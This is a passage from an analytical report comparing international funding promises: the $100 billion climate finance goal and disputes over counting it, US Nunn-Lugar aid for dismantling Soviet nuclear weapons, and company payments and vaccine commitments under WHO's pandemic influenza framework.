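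In its press release *Rich countries exaggerating “true value” of climate finance by about $100 billion*, Oxfam accuses donors of having "inflated" their contribution. In the more careful method note, Kowalzig and colleagues write that their results do not make the reported figures erroneous, or inconsistent with how developed countries agreed to measure the goal. The charge of exaggeration holds only if donors present the total as a measure of what the finance cost them. In 2009, developed countries promised to "mobilise" money from public and private sources, and they did not exclude loans.

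Valuing every guarantee and equity stake at zero is also strict. An aid agency that guarantees a risky wind farm bears a cost if the project fails, and Kowalzig and colleagues acknowledge that public equity can help bring in other finance. Their estimate is good evidence that donors gave up far less than $137 billion, but weaker evidence of the exact amount.

The OECD defends its framework as "robust" and consistent with the reporting rules that the parties to the Paris Agreement adopted. This reasonably answers the suggestion that the OECD made up its own definitions, but it doesn't show that the rules were fair. The parties adopted them in 2018, nine years after donors set the goal, and according to Kowalzig and colleagues, reporting grant equivalents remained voluntary because developed countries resisted making it compulsory.

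Eurodad calls the OECD's perspective "largely donor-driven". It especially objects to counting export credits, which it says mainly benefit companies in the donor countries. It also complains that the OECD's country list leaves out several vulnerable small islands. This objection is less convincing, because the list published in 2026 includes Antigua and Barbuda, the Bahamas, Barbados and the Seychelles.

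### Whether the money was additional

Neither the OECD's method nor Oxfam's can show whether a donor paid for climate projects by cutting its other aid. Hijauku's *New OECD figures show climate finance reaching $136.7bn in 2024* reports campaigners' concern that donors are repackaging shrinking aid budgets as climate finance. Twelve major donors announced aid cuts in 2024 and 2025, and if climate finance holds steady while total aid falls, its share of aid will rise. A rising share would be consistent with repackaging, but also with ministers protecting climate programmes from aid cuts they would have made anyway.

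Pettinotti and colleagues counted a country's climate finance as additional if the country gave 0.7% of its national income in aid, a long-standing UN target, and provided a fair share of the $100 billion on top of that. Denmark, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden met both conditions. The test identifies generous donors but does not show what they would have done without the goal. A country could pass after moving money out of health programmes, and a less generous country could fail even though all its climate finance was new.

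The critics' legal argument is stronger under the 1992 convention, which requires "new and additional" money, than under the $100 billion goal, which omits that phrase.

### Dividing the goal into national shares

Governments never divided the $100 billion goal among themselves, so researchers have calculated each country's share. Pettinotti and colleagues did this for the 23 countries with financial obligations under the convention, giving equal weight to each country's percentage of the group's national income, carbon dioxide emissions since 1990 and population. A country with 6% of the income, 3% of the emissions and 6% of the people would owe 5%, or $5 billion a year. They compared these shares with the public finance each country provided in 2023, including its portion of development bank lending.

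| Country | Fair share ($bn) | Provided in 2023 ($bn) | Provided/fair share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 44.73 | 18.41 | 41% |
| Japan | 10.60 | 22.26 | 210% |
| Germany | 8.22 | 14.37 | 175% |
| United Kingdom | 5.85 | 6.06 | 104% |
| France | 5.30 | 11.99 | 226% |
| Italy | 4.66 | 3.40 | 73% |
| Canada | 4.29 | 3.39 | 79% |
| Spain | 3.47 | 1.94 | 56% |
| Australia | 3.01 | 1.69 | 56% |
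| Greece | 0.77 | 0.17 | 22% |
| Norway | 0.61 | 2.31 | 376% |

Fifteen of the 23 countries provided their fair share, up from seven in 2017–2020, according to an earlier analysis that Colenbrander presented. The other eight fell short by a total of $32.5 billion, of which the United States accounted for $26.3 billion. Countries that exceeded their share did so by a total of $30.7 billion, which almost filled the gap. Japan and France supplied 60% of this excess. Both lend heavily, so they will get much of the money back, and a comparison based on grant equivalents would rank them lower.

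The American shortfall is partly a result of leaving out private finance, which the United States has been good at mobilising. When Pettinotti and colleagues assumed that private investors covered $20 billion of the goal and divided only the remaining $80 billion among countries, Ireland reached its share and Canada came within one percentage point. The United States would still have provided only about 51% of its share.

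The choice of formula makes a bigger difference. If governments had applied the Multilateral Fund's 22% cap to the climate goal, the United States would have owed at most $22 billion, and it provided 84% of that. The remaining donors would have owed $78 billion, slightly less than the $79.8 billion they provided. Other researchers have reached harsher conclusions. *Study*, Murray's article for BusinessGreen, reports a finding that eight in ten industrialised countries provided less than their proportional share.

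A fair-share figure is therefore a judgement about justice, and the United States never accepted any such figure. It could provide less than half of what ODI considered fair without violating any commitment, because the only commitment was collective and developed countries together passed $100 billion that year.

When a fund sets each country's share, anyone with the payment records can calculate who fell short. The IAEA can list what Spain left unpaid in 2024 to the nearest euro, even though Spain had no legal duty to pay it. Nobody can draw up such a list for the climate goal, because it set no shares, and the OECD does not publish how much each country contributed to the total it reports. Agreed shares would not have made the US Congress vote for more money, but they would have shown each year which governments were behind.

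### Whether developed countries met the goal

By the OECD's count, donors missed the goal by $16.7 billion in 2020 and $10.4 billion in 2021, then met it each year from 2022 to 2024. Not all developing countries accepted this. Ministers who discussed the goal in November 2024 had "divergent views" on whether donors had met it by 2022, according to the UNFCCC's *Sixth biennial high-level ministerial dialogue on climate finance* (2025). The summary also says that the delay and the lack of an agreed definition and accounting method undermined some countries' trust in the talks.

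Only some of the participants' objections affect whether the goal was met. Without any private money or export credits, the total would still have exceeded $100 billion in 2023 and 2024, when public finance alone came to $104.3 billion and $101.6 billion. It would have fallen short in 2022, when public finance was $91.6 billion.

Excluding loans on ordinary terms has a larger effect. Eurodad notes that loans made up 90% of multilateral climate finance and that only about a quarter of them were concessional. If those proportions held in 2024, excluding the non-concessional loans would cut the total by about $39 billion, to roughly $98 billion, even with private finance included. Such loans can still be useful, because development banks usually lend more cheaply than the market. But a government that must repay the full sum with interest has reason to doubt that anyone else has covered its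 costs.

Recipients also judge the money by how easily they can get it. At the same meeting, many participants complained about complicated applications, long waits for disbursement and requirements that recipients provide part of the funding themselves. The OECD's total does not reflect these burdens, which fall hardest on the smallest and poorest governments because they have few officials to write proposals.

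Many participants argued that $100 billion had been too little from the start. Unlike the Multilateral Fund's budgets, the figure was not based on a costed estimate of need, and later estimates of need vary too much to give a reliable ratio of finance to need. Oxfam's *Climate Finance Shadow Report 2025* (2025) puts annual needs at $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion in public finance, measured in grant equivalents. An expert group cited by Pettinotti and colleagues estimated that developing countries would need $200 billion to $300 billion a year in concessional finance by 2030. Oxfam's upper estimate of donors' effort in 2024 would cover at most 4.5% of the needs in its own report and 22% of those estimated by the expert group.

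The figures for 2025 may widen the disagreement. *Wealthy countries' climate finance hit record high in 2024, OECD says* (Abnett, 2026) reports that they could show a drop. Oxfam forecast in October 2025 that public climate finance might fall to between $73 billion and $79 billion in 2025. If private finance and export credits stayed at their 2024 level, the total would still be at least $108 billion. The OECD could then report in 2027 that donors had met the goal in its final year, even though their public finance had fallen by more than a quarter.

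## United States aid for dismantling Soviet nuclear weapons

The Nunn-Lugar programme, officially called Cooperative Threat Reduction, is easier to audit than the climate goal because the United States was its only donor. Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), published what the programme planned, contracted and spent in each country. The aid came slowly, but Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up all the nuclear warheads on their soil by the end of 1996, before most of the planned aid had arrived.

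When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 warheads for long-range missiles and bombers, more than Britain, France and China combined. Kazakhstan had 104 SS-18s, the largest Soviet missile, and Belarus had 81 mobile missiles. According to *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011), written by a former American diplomat who worked on the negotiations, some American officials thought Ukraine should keep nuclear weapons as protection against Russia. Secretary of State James Baker wanted Russia to be the only nuclear power left in the region, and no one in the government challenged him. Russia increased the pressure by refusing to bring START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range weapons, into force until Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had joined the NPT as states without nuclear weapons.

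### Equipment and contracts instead of cash

Under the programme, the US Defense Department generally bought equipment, fuel, training and construction work for recipient governments instead of giving them cash. The first deliveries to Russia, in July 1992, included 250 sets of armoured blankets from American army surplus to protect warheads in transit.

Before any aid arrived, Congress had to set the year's spending, the president had to certify the recipient, and the department had to notify Congress at least 15 days before committing the money. The two governments also had to sign an umbrella agreement and a separate agreement for each type of project. The umbrella agreement exempted the aid from local taxes, protected the United States and its contractors against claims for damage, and gave American officials the right to check how the recipient used the equipment.

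Congress provided around $300 million to $400 million a year (Woolf, *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs*, 2002). This amount was not based on an estimate of need. Executive branch officials told GAO auditors that the programme would keep requesting $400 million a year because they believed Congress found that figure acceptable (*Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 1994). The department later estimated the whole programme's cost at $3.2 billion through 2001, while Russia estimated that destroying its chemical weapons alone would cost about $3.3 billion.

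The certification rules could stop money that Congress had already approved. In 1996 the president could not certify that Russia was complying with its obligations on biological weapons, so $60 million could not go there. Officials took the money from a project to destroy Russian chemical weapons and moved it to dismantling work in the other three countries, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1996). The project lost most of its $73 million budget for the year, although the United States wanted those weapons destroyed. In 1997 the United States stopped aid to Belarus because of its government's human rights record, a few months after the last warheads had left the country. Analysts have debated the president's power to waive such conditions, according to the Congressional Research Service (2009).

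### Why the money moved slowly

For the programme's first two years, Congress gave it no money of its own but let the Defense Department transfer up to $400 million a year from its other accounts. Officials therefore had to find other activities to take the money from. Permission to transfer each year's money expired after two years. When the first year's permission expired in September 1993, officials had failed to transfer $212 million of the $400 million, and the programme lost access to it.

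Agreements with the recipients also took time. GAO blamed Ukraine for a delay of nearly a year in signing an agreement on dismantling missiles and bombers, which held up the first $135 million. But American policy would have blocked the money for part of that time anyway, because until June 1993 the United States required Ukraine's parliament to ratify START I and approve joining the NPT before it would provide aid. The United States then offered to start aid once Ukraine began removing warheads from its missiles, and the two governments concluded their umbrella agreement in October.

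Liability was a recurring obstacle. American companies did not want to handle rocket fuel in a country whose courts might hold them responsible for an accident, so the US government insisted that the recipient government accept liability. Recipients thought this was one-sided because they would have to pay for a contractor's mistake.

American purchasing practice slowed the aid further. The law encouraged the department to use American technology and companies where feasible, and contracts had to go through federal procurement. In one case, officials planned to give Russia surplus American railcars for carrying warheads. The cars were difficult to adapt to Russian railways, so the department spent two years developing kits to improve Russian railcars instead.

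Spending accelerated once the main agreements were in place and Congress began appropriating money directly, starting with the 1994 budget. Total disbursements rose from about $50 million in June 1994 to $177 million in May 1995 and $571 million in August 1996.

The table below shows funding by country, in millions of dollars. "Planned" means the amount the department intended to commit in 1994, or the amount it had notified Congress about by 1996. An obligation is a signed contract or other binding commitment to pay. Each 1996 figure is the sum of the amounts GAO lists for that country's projects.

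| Country | Planned, June 1994 | Obligated, June 1994 | Disbursed, June 1994 | Planned, Aug. 1996 | Obligated, Aug. 1996 | Disbursed, Aug. 1996 | Disbursed/planned, Aug. 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 273.2 | 12.2 | 0.03 | 396 | 299 | 159 | 40% |
| Kazakhstan | 99.6 | 2.2 | 0 | 172 | 90 | 29 | 17% |
| Belarus | 74.6 | 14.9 | 1.9 | 119 | 71 | 42 | 35% |
| Russia | 483.8 | 187.8 | 45.5 | 746 | 543 | 313 | 42% |

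By June 1994 the United States had disbursed $30,000 of the $273 million it planned to spend in Ukraine. This figure understates the help Ukraine had received, because the Defense Department had answered an emergency request for cranes, vehicles, tools and fuel, and its payment records lagged behind deliveries. Still, the department had committed less than 5% of the planned money.

The presidents' statement of January 1994 guaranteed Ukraine at least $175 million. By August 1996 the department had signed contracts worth well over that amount, but its recorded disbursements were still about $16 million short of it.

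### Warheads in exchange for reactor fuel

Ukraine wanted payment for its warheads as well as help with dismantling. The warheads contained highly enriched uranium, which Russia could dilute and turn into fuel for nuclear power stations. In September 1993 the Russian and Ukrainian presidents announced a swap of warheads for fuel, but the deal collapsed almost immediately. Critics in Kyiv thought Ukraine had given up too much, and the two sides disputed whether Ukraine had agreed to transfer "all" its warheads. The United States then joined the talks directly, which led to the Trilateral Statement of January 1994.

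The statement's annex set the terms of the first exchange, but Russia's atomic energy ministry could not afford to start making the fuel. The United States therefore advanced the ministry $60 million, which it would deduct from its payments under an existing agreement to buy diluted uranium from Russian warheads.

Two further promises were too sensitive to publish, so the presidents put them in private letters. Ukraine promised to transfer every warhead by 1 June 1996, but its president did not want parliament to know that the transfer would take far less than the seven years START I allowed. Russia promised to compensate Ukraine for the uranium in the smaller, short-range warheads Russia had taken back in 1992, but feared that other former Soviet republics would then ask for the same.

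In February 1994 Russian and Ukrainian officials agreed on monthly schedules for warheads and fuel. Russia would also write off $400 million to $520 million of Ukraine's energy debt as payment for the short-range warheads. American officials had pointed out that Russia was unlikely to collect this debt, so writing it off probably cost Russia much less than its face value. Russia also let Ukrainian experts watch the dismantling so they could confirm that nobody reused the warheads.

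Ukraine sent the first 60 warheads in March, and in April its officials confirmed that fuel had begun to arrive. The annex required an average of 20 warheads a month for the first ten months, but Ukraine sent about 70 a month over the whole period. The matching schedules limited what each side could lose if the other stopped. In May 1996 a dispute over the debt write-off threatened the final shipments, but the governments settled it and the last two trains left on 31 May.

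The schedules did not cover the American dismantling aid. Two months after the last warheads left Ukraine, the United States had not disbursed 60% of the money it planned to spend there. Ukraine had lost its strongest source of leverage, but it still had missiles and silos that the United States wanted destroyed, which gave the United States a reason to keep paying. The security assurances in the statement became the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994.

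### What the aid helped to dismantle

| Country | Weapons inherited | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | About 1,900 long-range warheads, 176 missiles in silos, 44 bombers | Last warheads left in May 1996; last silo destroyed in October 2001 |
| Kazakhstan | 104 SS-18 missiles in silos, about 40 bombers | Bombers in Russia by the end of 1994; last warheads left in April 1995; silos destroyed by late 1996 |
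| Belarus | 81 mobile missiles | 45 in Russia by the end of 1994; the last left in November 1996 |

The United States paid for only part of this work. Russia took back the warheads and, in the late 1990s, bought some of Ukraine's missiles and bombers, usually by cancelling debt.

In Ukraine, the programme provided fuel, cranes and vehicles to help move the warheads. It also helped Ukraine complete a plant for neutralising its SS-19s, the more numerous of its two types of missile, and hired a contractor to destroy their silos. It supplied tanks and a storage site for nearly 4,000 tonnes of rocket fuel, which is toxic and must be removed before a missile can be cut up. In Kazakhstan, it began closing the 186 tunnels at Degelen Mountain where the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons.

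By 2012 the programme's official tally for the former Soviet Union included more than 7,600 deactivated warheads and about 900 destroyed intercontinental missiles. The tally is a fair record of the dismantling the programme supported, but it does not show how much of this would have happened without American help.

### Whether the aid caused the disarmament

The case for the aid is weakest in Russia. GAO found in 1994 that Russia could meet its START I limits on its own, because the Soviet Union had dismantled weapons under earlier treaties for decades. It also found that American officials had overstated Russia's need for help. Russia reached its limit on missiles and bombers before much of the aid arrived. The Defense Department replied that the Soviet break-up had left equipment and skilled staff outside Russia, and that the aid would speed up the work. A Russian official later told the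 auditors that Russia had dismantled more systems in one year with American aid than in all the years without it. This may be true, but he had good reason to praise a programme that was still providing aid. According to its own plan, the programme generally relied on recipients' statements to link dismantling to particular projects.

Ukraine needed the help much more. GAO concluded that Ukraine probably could not have met its START I requirements without American aid. In 1994, when Ukraine's economy was collapsing, the United States planned to cover more than 70% of the estimated cost of dismantling the country's missiles and bombers.

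It is harder to establish whether the aid also persuaded Ukraine to disarm, because Ukraine had other reasons to do so. Its parliament declared in July 1990 that Ukraine would not accept, produce or acquire nuclear weapons, more than a year before Congress created the programme. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear. Soon after independence, missile force officers and officials discussed what keeping the weapons would involve. Many warheads and missiles would reach the end of their service lives by the late 1990s, and Ukraine had no test site to check whether ageing warheads still worked. Replacing the Soviet nuclear infrastructure would have cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions. Officials also expected that keeping the weapons would damage relations with the United States and Europe without helping much against Russian political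 pressure.

Ukraine was inclined to disarm for these reasons, but its parliament still held out for better terms. In November 1993 it approved START I on conditions that included financial aid, compensation and security guarantees, and suggested that Ukraine had to eliminate only 42% of its warheads. Three weeks after the Trilateral Statement, it ratified the treaty without those conditions by 260 votes to 3. The timing is good evidence that the package mattered, but the vote does not show how much the aid contributed, because the package also included fuel, debt relief and security assurances. Russian nationalists' strong result in Russia's December 1993 election had also made Ukraine more anxious for Western support.

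Kazakhstan joined the NPT in February 1994, and four months later the United States had still not disbursed any money there, so the prospect of aid might explain the decision but aid already spent can't. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) concluded that the programme had "significantly influenced" the decisions of recipients other than Ukraine, and the Defense Department called the effect of its offers important but impossible to quantify. Belarus and Kazakhstan had agreed with Russia fairly quickly on removing their weapons, so the aid probably did more to make disarmament faster and safer than to bring it about.

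### American contractors and officers' homes

Russian and Ukrainian officials complained that too much of the money went to American companies. The clearest example was defence conversion, the attempt to turn arms factories to civilian production. The department hired American firms to create new businesses out of local factories. Three of the four Russian enterprises it chose would remain state-owned, and GAO warned that the aid could benefit their weapons business.

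Local companies did get some of the work. A Ukrainian company designed the missile neutralisation plant, and in 1996 the programme paid a Russian railyard almost $1 million to install fire and intrusion detectors on railcars that carried warheads. GAO's tables don't separate American from local suppliers, so they don't show how much of the money stayed in the United States. An American crane works as well as a local one for dismantling missiles, but buying it creates no jobs for the people who used to build or guard them.

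Housing for officers was another disappointment. American analysts expected at least 20,000 officers of the Soviet missile forces to lose their posts, and many had nowhere to live once their bases closed. The department planned to set up businesses to house and retrain them. One contract in Ukraine was for about 300 homes, far fewer than the officers needed. In 1996 Congress barred the programme from spending new money on housing or job retraining, because many members thought defence money should only pay for eliminating weapons. The United States never promised every officer a home, but its plans had encouraged them to expect more than they received.

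### The end of cooperation with Russia

The umbrella agreement with Russia, signed in 1992 for seven years, had to be renewed periodically, so either government could easily leave by letting it expire. They extended it in 1999 and 2006, but in October 2012 Russia announced that it would not extend the agreement again on the same terms. Russia no longer depended on American money because its oil revenues had risen, and it had long objected to the liability rules and to American access to its military sites.

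American access to Russian sites had caused disputes from the start. In the mid-1990s Russian officials refused to let American auditors visit the military sites that held donated emergency equipment, and brought the equipment to the auditors instead. The United States also planned to spend at least $185 million on a facility at Mayak to store uranium and plutonium from dismantled weapons, although the two governments had not yet agreed how Americans could confirm what was inside. While Russia needed the money and relations were fairly good, such disputes delayed projects but did not end the programme.

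The agreement expired in June 2013. A narrower arrangement allowed some work on securing nuclear materials to continue, but the Defense Department stopped helping Russia dismantle missiles and destroy chemical weapons. Relations worsened sharply after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Congress restricted new spending on nuclear security in Russia, and that December Russian officials told American officials that Russia would end most of the remaining joint work.

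Neither government broke a treaty by withdrawing, because START I did not oblige the United States to pay for dismantling or Russia to accept help. Unlike the Multilateral Fund, the programme had no governing committee of donors and recipients. The aid lasted only as long as both governments wanted it, and Russia withdrew first.

The break did less damage to completed projects than to continuing ones. The silos remained destroyed, and Russia finished eliminating its declared chemical weapons in 2017, partly at a plant the United States had helped to build. But guarding nuclear materials requires staff, maintenance and new equipment every year. Russia now had to pay for all of it, and American officials could no longer visit most of the sites to check whether it did.

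## Industry payments under the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework

In early 2007 Indonesia announced that it had stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to WHO's laboratory network. By then the virus had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country. Governments usually gave the network samples for free, and its laboratories passed suitable strains to vaccine manufacturers. Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without the government's consent. In a pandemic Indonesia would probably have struggled to buy that vaccine, because richer countries had already reserved much of what the world's factories could make.

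The refusal alarmed other governments, because laboratories need fresh samples to see whether a virus is starting to spread more easily between people. Talks on a fairer system began that year but stalled. During the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, vaccines ran short and donated doses reached developing countries slowly, according to WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework Partnership Contribution High Level Implementation Plan I* (2018). Governments then resumed the talks and in May 2011 adopted the framework, which ties virus sharing to companies' payments and supply contracts. This is the only one of the five promises that governments made mainly on behalf of private firms.

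### Setting and dividing the bill

The yearly sum is about $28 million, half of what the laboratory network cost to run in 2010. WHO sends a questionnaire every year to find out who should pay. According to WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution*, the questionnaire goes to existing contributors, to companies and institutions that do influenza research, and to everyone recorded as receiving virus material under the framework.

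A company's bill depends mainly on its influenza sales. Suppose that all the contributors together sell $7 billion of influenza products a year, and one vaccine maker sells $350 million. If the shares are strictly proportional, the vaccine maker owes:

$350 million / $7 billion × $28 million = $1.4 million

That is 0.4% of its influenza sales. Actual bills can differ because WHO does not base them on sales alone, but the example still shows why companies care who else is on the list. If WHO failed to identify a competitor with sales of $1 billion, the remaining firms would divide the same $28 million, and this company's bill would rise to $1.63 million.

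Companies began paying before anyone had agreed on a formula. In October 2012, countries were sharing viruses but industry had not yet paid anything (Intellectual Property Watch, 2012). Margaret Chan, then WHO's Director-General, said companies offered to start paying and work out the method later, and that she was advised to accept. The companies based the first payments on market share (Intellectual Property Watch, 2013). WHO completed the formula in May 2013 after close consultation with manufacturers.

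WHO has not raised the annual contribution for inflation. Its advisers discussed updating the amount and the formula in March 2023, but in 2026 WHO still listed the contribution as $28 million a year. American consumer prices rose by almost half between 2010 and 2025, so the same payment now buys what about $19 million bought in 2010. To keep up with prices, the contribution would have had to rise to about $41 million. WHO could charge more without amending the framework, because the contribution is tied to the network's running costs.

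### Why companies pay

Companies have no legal duty to pay, so WHO can rely only on skilful negotiation and the threat of public embarrassment, as independent experts told it in a 2016 review of the framework. Because governments had adopted the framework, they could press companies based in their countries to pay.

The reviewers credited much of the early success to the companies' part in designing the formula. The payment is also small compared with what companies get from the network. Its laboratories track how influenza changes, and twice a year WHO uses their findings to recommend strains for the seasonal vaccine, which manufacturers sell whether or not there is a pandemic. A company that refused to pay would save little and annoy an organisation whose work it depends on.

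Few companies share the bill, so a missing payer is easier to notice. Intellectual Property Watch (2015) reported that WHO had received $25,925,690 from 30 contributors by 1 April 2015, an average of about $864,000 each. This appears to be the money for 2014 alone. Some campaigners and industry representatives told the reviewers that not every company that should contribute was doing so. A high collection rate does not show whether they were right, because it covers only the companies that WHO has billed.

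### The payment record

The table shows what companies had paid by 30 June 2023, according to WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2023). WHO publishes the percentages, and the dollar amounts are calculated from those percentages and the $28 million target.

| Year | Due ($m) | Collected by June 2023 ($m) | Collected/due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 28 | 27.7 | 99% |
| 2014 | 28 | 27.2 | 97% |
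| 2015 | 28 | 27.4 | 98% |
| 2016 | 28 | 27.2 | 97% |
| 2017 | 28 | 27.2 | 97% |
| 2018 | 28 | 27.2 | 97% |
| 2019 | 28 | 27.2 | 97% |
| 2020 | 28 | 27.4 | 98% |
| 2021 | 28 | 27.2 | 97% |
| 2022 | 28 | 19.0 | 68% |

WHO had collected $282.9 million in all. Subtracting the amounts in the table leaves about $18 million for 2012, when companies paid voluntarily. WHO sent the 2023 invoices only at the end of June, so it had not yet received anything for that year.

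The low figure for 2022 mostly reflects late payment. Only 55% of the money for 2021 arrived in the year of the invoice, but 97% had arrived by mid-2023. For 2022, 52% arrived in the first year and another 16% in the following six months. WHO aimed to collect everything in the year of the invoice, so it missed its target by almost half in both years. Even when the money eventually arrives, the delay may affect health ministries waiting for laboratory equipment.

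By the framework's fifteenth anniversary in 2026, the total had reached $350 million, according to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*. If this figure covers payments through the end of 2025, companies had paid roughly 91% of the $364 million due for 2013 to 2025. That is slightly lower than the earlier pattern would predict, even if half of the 2025 money had not yet arrived. The total is rounded and its closing date is uncertain, so it is weak evidence that companies have become less willing to pay.

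### Preparedness spending and the pandemic reserve

Part of the money pays for preparations now, and WHO keeps the rest to respond to the next influenza pandemic. According to WHO's *Decision concerning the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2017), the Director-General proposes the split to the Executive Board on the advice of the framework's advisory group. Until 2017, 70% went to preparedness and 30% to response.

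These percentages apply to what remains after overheads. Of the $142 million that WHO had received by the end of 2017, $79 million was for preparedness, $36 million for the reserve, $13 million for the framework's secretariat and $14 million for WHO's general support costs. About 19% of the companies' money therefore went on administration.

Between 2014 and 2017 WHO spent most of the preparedness money, $42.9 million, on laboratories and surveillance. Among the 43 countries it prioritized for this work, the number able to detect unusual outbreaks of respiratory disease rose from 7 to 35. The number of countries worldwide that routinely shared seasonal influenza viruses rose from 90 to 132. Other donors and the countries themselves also paid for such work, so the contribution can't account for all of the improvement.

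The framework's main purpose, however, was to get countries to share viruses that might cause a pandemic. In 2022 only 57% of the countries with human cases of animal influenza did so, down from 80% in the previous measurement. There were only seven such countries, so one or two can change the percentage a great deal, and a laboratory may fail to share a virus because the sample is too poor to use. Even so, after a decade in which companies paid nearly all they owed, some countries still did not share viruses.

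The reserve had grown to $76.7 million by June 2023, including interest and support costs. No influenza pandemic has occurred since 2009, so WHO has not needed the reserve for its main purpose. WHO has sometimes been slow to spend its preparedness money. Three-quarters of the way through the 2022–2023 budget period, for example, it had spent $18.3 million of a $30 million budget.

### Reserved vaccines and medicines

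The companies' second promise is to supply products once a pandemic begins. Their contract with WHO, called a Standard Material Transfer Agreement 2, stays in force until the end of the next influenza pandemic. Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns on access to medicines, calls the obligations a "menu". A maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two options, such as donating a share of its vaccine output, reserving a share for WHO to buy at an affordable price, or licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Research institutions sign a version that does not require them to offer anything.

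Unlike the yearly payment, this contract is legally binding. WHO can also stop a company that refuses to sign from receiving viruses with pandemic potential through the network. It treats this as a last resort, since cutting off a vaccine manufacturer could harm the people the framework is meant to protect. WHO first writes to the company, then approaches its senior managers and home government. By 2016 these steps had helped advance negotiations with two manufacturers.

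By September 2016, more than five years after governments adopted the framework, only 4 of 32 vaccine manufacturers had signed contracts with WHO. But WHO had started with large producers, including GSK, Sanofi Pasteur and the Serum Institute of India, so these four contracts were expected to cover 350 million doses, or 7% to 10% of world capacity. By mid-2023, 44% of vaccine and antiviral manufacturers had signed, and the expected total had risen to more than 420 million doses. The contracts cover about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, according to the latest figure.

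Commitments of antiviral drugs, by contrast, have fallen. As of 2016, companies had committed to donate 2 million treatment courses and had reserved another 8 million for WHO to buy. WHO now reports up to 5 million courses in total. It has also secured 250,000 diagnostic kits.

Even if companies deliver all 420 million doses of vaccine, that is enough to give one dose to about 5% of the world's population. People often need two doses against an unfamiliar influenza virus, and at two doses each the supply would cover less than 3%. Some of the doses are also for sale. At an assumed price of $3 a dose, the entire reserve of $76.7 million would buy only about 26 million doses.

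Nobody knows whether the doses would arrive, because the contracts date from after the 2009 pandemic and do not cover COVID-19, which a coronavirus causes. The 2016 review identified several ways in which delivery could fail:

- A government could stop a factory in its territory from exporting vaccine until its own population had enough.
- Other buyers may have advance contracts for the same doses, and the manufacturer might have to supply them first.
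- UN agencies can accept only vaccines that WHO has checked for quality, a process called prequalification. In 2016 only seven influenza vaccine manufacturers had a prequalified product.
- A factory can't make seasonal and pandemic vaccine at the same time, so someone has to decide when to switch. Switching too early could cause deaths from seasonal influenza.

Export bans are the most worrying of these. In 2021 India held back exports of COVID-19 vaccine during a severe wave of infections, and the Serum Institute could not make its planned deliveries to COVAX, the international programme that supplied poorer countries. The company has one of the largest influenza contracts with WHO. Such contracts bind only the manufacturer, so its government can still block exports. The reviewers therefore recommended that governments commit in advance to allowing the doses to be exported.

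### The Pandemic Agreement's annex

After COVID-19, governments set out to build a similar system for other diseases, and in May 2025 they adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement. Article 12 sets the main terms for pathogen access and benefit-sharing and leaves the details to an annex. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would give WHO access to a target of 20% of its vaccines, treatments and diagnostics as it produces them. It would donate at least 10% of production and reserve the rest of the 20% for WHO at affordable prices. The agreement also provides for yearly payments but does not set a sum. The influenza framework, by comparison, lets a vaccine manufacturer choose options that include no donation.

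Companies do not owe any of this yet, because the agreement cannot open for signature until governments adopt the annex. They missed their first deadline in May 2026 and gave themselves another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that a special session could have adopted the annex sooner, but that negotiators thought this unlikely. After a two-week round of talks in November, governments reaffirmed their aim to finish in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

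African governments and the European Union have each proposed a model. Like the influenza framework, both include a laboratory network coordinated by WHO and legally binding contracts with companies. They also cover genetic sequences, which the influenza contracts largely leave out. Sequences matter because a company can now design a vaccine from a published one without receiving a physical sample. The two models differ on where laboratories and databases would hold the material and data, the conditions for sharing them, and when a company's obligations would begin.

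#### Standard contracts or negotiated ones

More than 80 countries, mainly African and other developing countries, want the annex to include complete standard contracts, and they proposed drafts in December 2025. Under the alternative, the annex would set minimum requirements, and WHO would then negotiate with each manufacturer. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that nearly every regional bloc that spoke at the opening of the September 2026 round raised the issue.

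The influenza framework offers support for both fixed and flexible terms. WHO had a standard agreement, but its menu of options left so much to negotiate that most manufacturers had still not signed after twelve years. A fixed contract would avoid much of this delay. But the 2016 reviewers found that small manufacturers might need more flexibility. Some had already promised their entire output to their own governments, so they might be unable to accept terms that suited GSK.

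Governments also disagree about outbreaks that fall short of a pandemic. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that some developed countries want access to the pathogens involved without promising products at that stage. A delegate from a developing country replied that developing countries could not accept a duty to share without contracts and early benefits. Indonesia took a similar position in 2007. In September negotiators removed a note about possibly excluding influenza viruses from the annex, but they have not settled which pathogens it will cover.

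#### Where the leverage comes from

In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, a Knowledge Ecology International briefing for the negotiators, Love (2026) argues that controlling access to pathogens gives governments little power over companies. A manufacturer can often get a virus or its sequence elsewhere, and proving which sample it used may be impractical. Love would instead impose the obligations when a company seeks approval to sell its product.

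The influenza framework gives this argument some support. Roche, which makes the antiviral Tamiflu, used no virus material from the network and so did not sign a supply contract, though it voluntarily donated treatment courses. Health Policy Watch reports that governments have also worried that companies could avoid their obligations by using shared material indirectly.

But Love's approach would depend on the countries with the largest markets, because manufacturers most need approval from their regulators. Those governments would have to delay or refuse a vaccine that their own citizens were waiting for if its maker had not promised enough doses to other countries. WHO faces the same difficulty when it threatens to withhold a virus. Both threats are more credible before a pandemic than during one, which is a reason to get companies to sign early.

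## Whether assessed contributions are paid more reliably than voluntary ones

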